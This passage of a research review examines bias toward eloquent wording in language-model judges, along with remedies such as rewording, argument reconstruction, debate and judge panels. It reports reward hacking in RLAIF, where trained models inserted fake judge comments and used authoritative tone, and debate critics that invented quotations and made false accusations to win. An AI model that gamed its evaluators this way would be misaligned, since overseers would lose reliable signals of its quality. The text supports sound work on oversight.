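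The most careful test of plain rewording uses consumer complaints, not arguments. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini and a model called Jev then decided whether each complaint deserved nothing (0), a non-monetary remedy (1) or money (2). In the second condition, GPT-4o-mini first rewrote all the versions in one plain, polite, chronological style. The table gives the average differences in outcome between styles.

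| System | Difference | As written | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High minus low social status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev | College minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Jev | Old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |

All the differences were small before rewriting. For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting removed about 90% of both differences, though a smaller rerun was too imprecise to confirm this. For Jev, rewriting reversed the differences and left them almost as large. It's not clear why. Some of the original vocabulary survived, but that alone would not favour the other group.

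Both systems still responded to the facts after rewriting. Priest also edited some complaints to add a documented bank error, or to make the problem the customer's own mistake. After rewriting, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on these two versions was 99% as large as before. But individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. Two versions of one complaint don't turn into the same plain text, so rewriting replaces one difference in wording with another. In the earlier equation for a judge's score, rewriting lowered GPT-4o-mini's average $\beta$ but preserved $\alpha$ and most of the noise.

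Plain rewording can also remove information. Suppose the writer of the sound speed-limit argument had said that "preliminary figures suggest" a 30% fall in injuries. A rewriter told to remove hedging might produce "injuries fell by 30%". Readers would no longer know that the figure might change, so the argument would seem better supported than it is. Deleting "probably" from a conclusion instead makes the argument weaker, because the same evidence then has to support a stronger claim.

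Priest told the rewriter to keep the strength and certainty of every claim, then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare each text with its rewrite. At least one model flagged 6.5% of the plain rewrites for a change that could affect the outcome, but both flagged only 0.2%. With so little agreement, the true error rate is hard to know. A cautious developer could keep every hedge, but the judge would then still penalize hedging.

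### Setting out the argument before judging it

Structure-first prompting has the judge write down the premises, the conclusion and the inference before it gives a verdict. For the reworded fallacy, the steps might go like this:

1. **List the premises.** The town lowered the limit on ten streets. Injuries there fell by 30%. Ambulance call-outs there fell by 28%.
2. **State the conclusion.** The lower limit certainly caused the fall in injuries.
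3. **Name the inference.** The argument goes from a change followed by a fall in injuries to a cause.
4. **Ask what would defeat it.** Something else may have reduced injuries that year, such as expensive fuel that kept people from driving.
5. **Check the premises against that possibility.** Less driving would have reduced injuries and call-outs alike, so none of the premises counts against it.
6. **Give the verdict.** The premises give the conclusion little support, and "certainly" goes far beyond them.

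For the sound argument, the fifth step comes out differently, because injuries did not fall on the comparison streets.

The third step is risky because a detector that recognizes a pattern of inference may treat the pattern itself as the flaw. ModernBERT appeared to do this, though Claude Sonnet 5 did it much less. The fourth and fifth steps matter more because they make the judge look for the missing evidence, but they also demand the most skill. Listing the premises neatly will not help a judge that cannot think of another explanation for the fall in injuries.

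The judge can also be too generous. Writers leave many assumptions unstated, so a model that reconstructs an argument usually has to fill some in. With the speed-limit fallacy, it might supply the missing comparison streets, as a careless rewriter might. It would then assess the sound argument and credit it to the writer of the fallacious one. To prevent this, the prompt can require the judge to quote the words behind each premise and mark anything it has supplied. The judge can then point out that the argument needs a comparison without assuming that the comparison exists.

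Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested two methods on judges that compared summaries of documents. In the first, the judge reasoned about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. In the second, it wrote short notes on each summary under the same headings, citing passages from the document, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. Confident wording swayed judges using the first method more than judges using neither, but it swayed judges using the second much less. One likely reason the first method didn't help is that a judge can still form a preference first and then fill in the criteria to match.

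Locked notes may work less well for arguments than for summaries. A judge can check a summary against its source document, but often has nothing to check an argument against. Locking also only stops the judge from revising its notes to suit its preference; the argument can still mislead it while it writes them. It might be safer to have one model extract the premises and another, which never sees the original wording, judge them.

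An older method uses software to extract an argument's structure. Lei and Huang (2024), in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*, observed that fallacies often contain a word such as "therefore" where the content does not support the connection. Their program finds these connecting words and gives the model a table of the statements each one joins. In one set of fallacies, this raised the share GPT-3.5 caught from 15% to 76%. The share of flagged texts that were in fact fallacies fell from 93% to 75%, so part of the gain came from flagging more texts.

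On another set, about climate change, two models with the table caught every fallacy. But only 69% of the texts they labeled fallacious were, which is also the share of fallacious texts in the test, so they must have labeled every text fallacious. Any test of structure-first prompting therefore needs sound arguments too, or a judge can seem to improve just by labeling more arguments fallacious.

### Formal checks on the reconstruction

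*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs arguments and checks them with software. The system first looks for fallacies, then has a model list the argument's premises and conclusion and translate them into formal logic. A solver checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion and removes any premises the proof doesn't need. A model then translates the result back into English and compares it with the original. If a check fails, the system tries again.

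Every reconstruction it produced in their test was valid, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting without the system. But validity isn't very informative here, because everyday arguments are rarely valid and the system makes them valid by adding a connecting premise. For the speed-limit fallacy, this premise could be "If the town lowered the limit and injuries and call-outs then fell, the lower limit caused the fall." The argument is then valid, like the earlier one about golden toasters, but its whole weakness is now in a premise that the solver can't assess. The sound argument would pass in the same way.

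The connecting premise is still useful because it makes explicit, without eloquent wording, what the reader has to accept. A judge could then rate how plausible that premise is. Comparing the reconstruction with the original text also matters. Ryu and colleagues found that 48.3% of an earlier system's reconstructions contained unnecessary premises, including rhetorical statements and repetitions. They added a check to exclude these, but a model carries it out.

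Ryu and colleagues trained small models on the reconstructions, and this improved most results on seven tests of reasoning about arguments. For one model, the score for judging legal arguments rose from 47.2 to 58.5. However, they left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered the scores, so these gains are weak evidence that such models would catch an eloquent fallacy. They also did not measure rhetorical bias directly, because they never compared reconstructions or verdicts for the same argument in different styles.

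A second kind of formal check looks at how the arguments in a debate bear on each other. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used a method called QuAD, which scores each argument from the arguments that attack or support it. If an argument starts with weight $w$ and another of strength $s$ bears on it, the new strength is

$$w(1-s) \text{ after an attack}, \qquad w + (1-w)s \text{ after support}$$

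Sanayei and colleagues started every argument at 0.5. In QuAD, one attack from an unchallenged argument lowers that score to 0.25, and one such supporter raises it to 0.75. If an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the two results.

Four models ranked the arguments in debates presented without the attack and support links. On a set of short debates, the average correlation with the QuAD ranking was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples that analysed the links between arguments. With the simple prompt, the models matched the QuAD ranking more closely for short arguments than for most longer ones, and the worked examples nearly removed this difference. For Llama 3 70B, changing the order of the arguments also reduced the correlation, although the links stayed the same.

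Sanayei and colleagues did not measure rhetorical bias directly either, and mention rhetorical cues only as something that might give arguments different starting weights. QuAD would also be a poor standard for soundness, because an argument's score depends on the replies to it. If nobody replied to either speed-limit argument, the sound one and the fallacious one would both stay at 0.5. A bad objection to the sound one would lower its score as much as a good objection would.

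To find out whether reconstruction removes the effect of style, someone could reconstruct the plain and eloquent versions of an argument separately and compare the results. Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, offer a suitable measure of similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \sigma \, \frac{\text{premises in common}}{\text{all distinct premises}} + (1 - \sigma) \, \frac{\text{consequences in common}}{\text{all distinct consequences}}$$

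The consequences are statements that follow from each conclusion, and $\sigma$ is the weight given to the premises. Statements with the same meaning count as one. The measure applies only to valid arguments, so each speed-limit argument needs its own connecting premise. The plain versions of the sound and fallacious arguments then share two of six distinct premises and have the same conclusion, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ their similarity is $0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{6} + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.67$. Two wordings of one argument should score 1, and a lower score would mean the wording had changed the claim or the reconstruction. Language models extract the premises and consequences, so people would still need to check a sample of the perfect scores in case a model had made the same generous addition to both versions.

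## What happens when model verdicts pick winners or train other models

A model judge with a slight preference for confident wording will usually still pick the sounder of two arguments. But developers also use judges to choose the best of many answers, and they train other models on the verdicts. In both cases, any feature that raises a text's score can help it win, so the winners tend to be more confidently worded as well as better reasoned.

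### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a judge scores $n$ texts and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the earlier equation for a judge's score, set $\alpha$ to 1 and leave out the noise, so that the score is

$$T = S + \beta R$$

Let soundness $S$ and rhetoric $R$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $\beta$ is how much rhetoric varies the score compared with soundness, and the variance of $T$ is $1 + \beta^2$. For normal variables like these, the expected soundness of a text with score $t$ is

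$$E[S \mid T = t] = \frac{\text{Cov}(S, T)}{\text{Var}(T)}\, t = \frac{t}{1 + \beta^2}$$

Let $e_n$ be the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the $n$ scores is then $e_n\sqrt{1 + \beta^2}$ on average, and substituting this for $t$ gives the expected soundness of the winner:

$$E[S_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{e_n}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2}}$$

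By the same steps, the winner's expected rhetoric is $\beta$ times as large. The table gives the winner's soundness in standard deviations above the average text.

| Texts to choose from | No weight on rhetoric ($\beta = 0$) | Rhetoric varies the score as much as soundness ($\beta = 1$) | Twice as much ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

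A judge with $\beta = 1$ needs about 100 texts to find a winner as sound as the one an unbiased judge finds among 16. The share of soundness lost is the same in every row, but the amount lost grows with the number of texts.

A small bias changes the winner's style much more than its soundness. A judge with $\beta = 0.2$ picks the less sound of two random texts about 6% of the time. When it picks from 16 texts, its winner is 0.03 standard deviations less sound than an unbiased judge's winner, but 0.35 standard deviations more rhetorical than the average text. With 1,000 texts, the rhetorical difference rises to 0.64 standard deviations.

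The best texts in a large pool also tend to be close in soundness. Two random texts differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best two of 16 differ by only 0.48. So even if style sways the judge only in close cases, it will determine the winner more often when there are many candidates.

The assumption that soundness and rhetoric are independent is important. If their correlation is $r$, the winner's expected soundness is

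$$\frac{e_n (1 + \beta r)}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2 + 2\beta r}}$$

If good reasoners also write well, with $r = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the winner among 16 scores 1.53 instead of 1.25. If writers with weak cases rely more on rhetoric, with $r = -0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the winner scores zero, no better than a text picked at random. With a stronger negative correlation, the winner would be less sound than average.

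The formula also assumes that the judge measures soundness perfectly and that the texts are independent. Sixteen answers by one model may all contain the same flaw, leaving little difference in soundness to select for. If answers can only be right or wrong, choosing among several right ones does not improve soundness.

Choosing the answer a judge finds most convincing can lower accuracy. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each of 28 programming questions, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and a weaker open model judged them. The researchers calculated how often the judge's favourite would be right if it chose from between 1 and 20 answers. Choosing from more answers raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, it raised the judge's approval but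 lowered accuracy, which can happen only if the more convincing answers tend to be wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that Sonnet often got wrong, and they didn't measure which features of the wrong answers convinced the judge.

### Training against a model judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. This cycle repeats many times, so training can make wording the judge favors steadily more common and more extreme, whereas picking a winner can only select wording that a candidate already contains. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn higher scores without doing the task better.

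In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read each solution and decided, without a reference answer, whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

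The judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

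An authoritative tone was one of several tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage it did alone. A fake comment from the judge is also closer to the notes to the grader in Hwang and colleagues' tests than to eloquent reasoning. But another of Kenton and colleagues' results suggests why such tricks spread. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same for every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. Confident phrasing fits this explanation because it can be added to any answer.

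They also tried two simpler remedies. In one, the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. This fits the evidence that pairwise judging magnifies small preferences. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell further.

### Debate and consultancy

A judge weaker than the model it supervises will miss some of that model's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second, equally capable model point them out. Two models answer a question and take turns making statements, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

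One example is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

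Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If both debaters argue optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP as well as perfect play in many board games.

Everyday arguments rarely end in a step that simple. An opponent could object that the ambulance call-outs in the speed-limit fallacy largely count the same injuries again, but the judge would still have to see why this matters, and Alice could give a confident but irrelevant reply. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether truth has an advantage in such a debate is an empirical question.

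Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the standard version, they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always sided with the adviser would be right half the time.

Early results were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

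| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made the model judge more accurate, because the debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Using the same kind of selection on consultants, who have no opponent to reply to them, made the judge less accurate.

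The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. They limited the arguments' length because model judges favoured longer ones.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the adviser in a consultancy chose which answer to defend, the judge found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. Judges were much better at rejecting a model's wrong choice when an opponent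 argued against it.

More recent evidence raises doubts about whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones when no opponent argues back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped human persuaders, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, so the findings are consistent with Khan and colleagues' results for consultants.

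### Why debate helps some judges and not others

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches 38 and then 53 people out of 92. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

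Because the people who read a debate started below 50%, some of their gain could have come from changing answers at random. Random changes can't explain all of it, since another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading a debate. However, this second gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The table shows results for the five proprietary models that judged the same kind of debates without being told what to believe beforehand.

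| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was significant at the usual 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by similar amounts after debate and under consultancy, but only the decline under consultancy was significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

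Other experiments have found clearer benefits for model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

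They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Checked for themselves, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
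| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The first three judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, while the last two often just summarized it. In the last two pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, so the judge had little to gain from its objections. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic recognizes correct solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's objections. With five pairs, they can't separate this explanation from a general difference in ability. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to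 help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Some accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judgments that had been right beforehand stayed right. After debate, model judges reached 69.8% accuracy, or 78.5% when their prompts described particular people and their beliefs.

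Several differences between the studies could explain the mixed results for models, including whether the debate gives the judge new information. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, and Rahman and colleagues' could cite sources, but Carro and colleagues' model judges probably knew many of the facts already. A judge that is already 85% or 90% accurate has little to learn from the debater defending the right answer and may still be misled by the one defending the wrong answer. The human judges knew much less about the topics at the start.

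Another is whether a debater has to defend something false. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater the false statement, while Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with a correct solution. The tasks also differ in how easily a judge can check an objection. The judge can work through a counterexample to a program, but may have no way to check a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft, one of Carro and colleagues' topics.

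A judge's prior beliefs also affect its accuracy. In some tests, Carro and colleagues used the prompt to give judges a true or false general belief about the topic. After the debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while those with a true belief improved slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told judges both to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so these results partly measure how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

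### Panels of judges

Adding judges, like adding human raters, doesn't remove a bias they share. If each judge's score contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a developer averages the scores of $k$ judges with the same $\beta$, the expected soundness of the winner becomes

$$\frac{e_n}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2 + \sigma^2/k}}$$

With 16 texts and both $\beta$ and $\sigma$ equal to 1, the text picked by one judge scores 1.02, and the text picked by seven judges scores 1.21. Adding more judges cannot raise the score above 1.25. A mixed panel can do better if its members' biases point in different directions, as they did for length in Soumik's tests.

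Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven judges. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of models did not improve significantly with either kind of vote, and seven judges were not significantly better than three.

They also let the judges on a panel discuss the debate before giving a final answer. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

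| Panel | Gave up a correct minority answer | Gave up a wrong minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, various models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, various models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, a minority was more likely to hold out if it was wrong than if it was right. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in this setting, which would count against the premise of debate. Alternatively, they suggest that judges given false beliefs may have held them more firmly. In the three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was not significant once they controlled for the judges' confidence.

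The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Requiring three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Whether debaters learn to exploit the judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training gives debaters far more opportunity to learn what sways a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success on a task in which debaters defended assigned answers.

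In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the mathematics task. The same model played both roles, writing solutions as Alice and criticizing them as Bob. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

Debate largely prevented the decline in accuracy that occurred without a critic. The judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and Alice did not learn to impersonate the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The researchers consider the small gain from debate at the peak less important than the fact that accuracy stayed there.

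But Bob learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default, and they prevented it by setting limits of 50 to 150 words. With the longest limit, Bob began to use bold text and emphatic language. One prompt told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded him only for defeating Alice, and by the end he rarely conceded.

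The problem was worse with a weaker judge that could not reason before answering. Bob invented quotations, wrote in capital letters and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, although she also wrote in capitals and made accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment in which another team used debate to train a smaller Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training continued.

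A critic may not need this training. When Arcadia Alignment added an ordinary critic to its selection experiment, accuracy on programming questions no longer fell. Selecting the critiques most damaging to each answer made no clear difference. Selection is a weaker pressure than training, so a trained critic might still help against a proposer that has learned to deceive.

A model that can tell whether a solution is correct can still struggle to persuade a judge of the correct verdict. Bob learned to classify solutions well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct classification, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of that verdict. They suggest the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

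All the training experiments in 2026 used problems with known answers, so the researchers could see when accuracy began to fall. A developer training a model to write essays or policy arguments would have no such measure. The judge's scores would keep rising, but the developer could not tell from them whether the reasoning had improved or only the wording.
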